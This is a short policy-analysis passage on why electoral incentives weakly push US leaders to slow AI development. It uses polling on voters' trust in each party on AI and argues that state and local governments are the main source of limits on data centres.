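Polls give a leader facing an election a reason to slow AI down. That incentive is weaker because few voters consider AI a top issue, the investment boom supports economic growth before the election, and candidates who favour the industry can expect campaign money from it. An accident would change these incentives, but it would probably happen after the vote.

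It was also unclear in September which party would benefit from AI as an issue. Quinnipiac found that voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC, which let people answer that they trusted neither party, found a near tie of 23% to 21%, with 39% choosing neither. The Democrats' victory in November is therefore poor evidence that voters punished Republicans over AI. Democrats had bigger leads on health care, and the cost of living was an issue long before data centres became one.

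Elections probably have more influence on governors, mayors and members of Congress, who can run again and whose voters live next to the building sites. That would explain why the limits have come mostly from states and towns. The new Congress could try to make them national law, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
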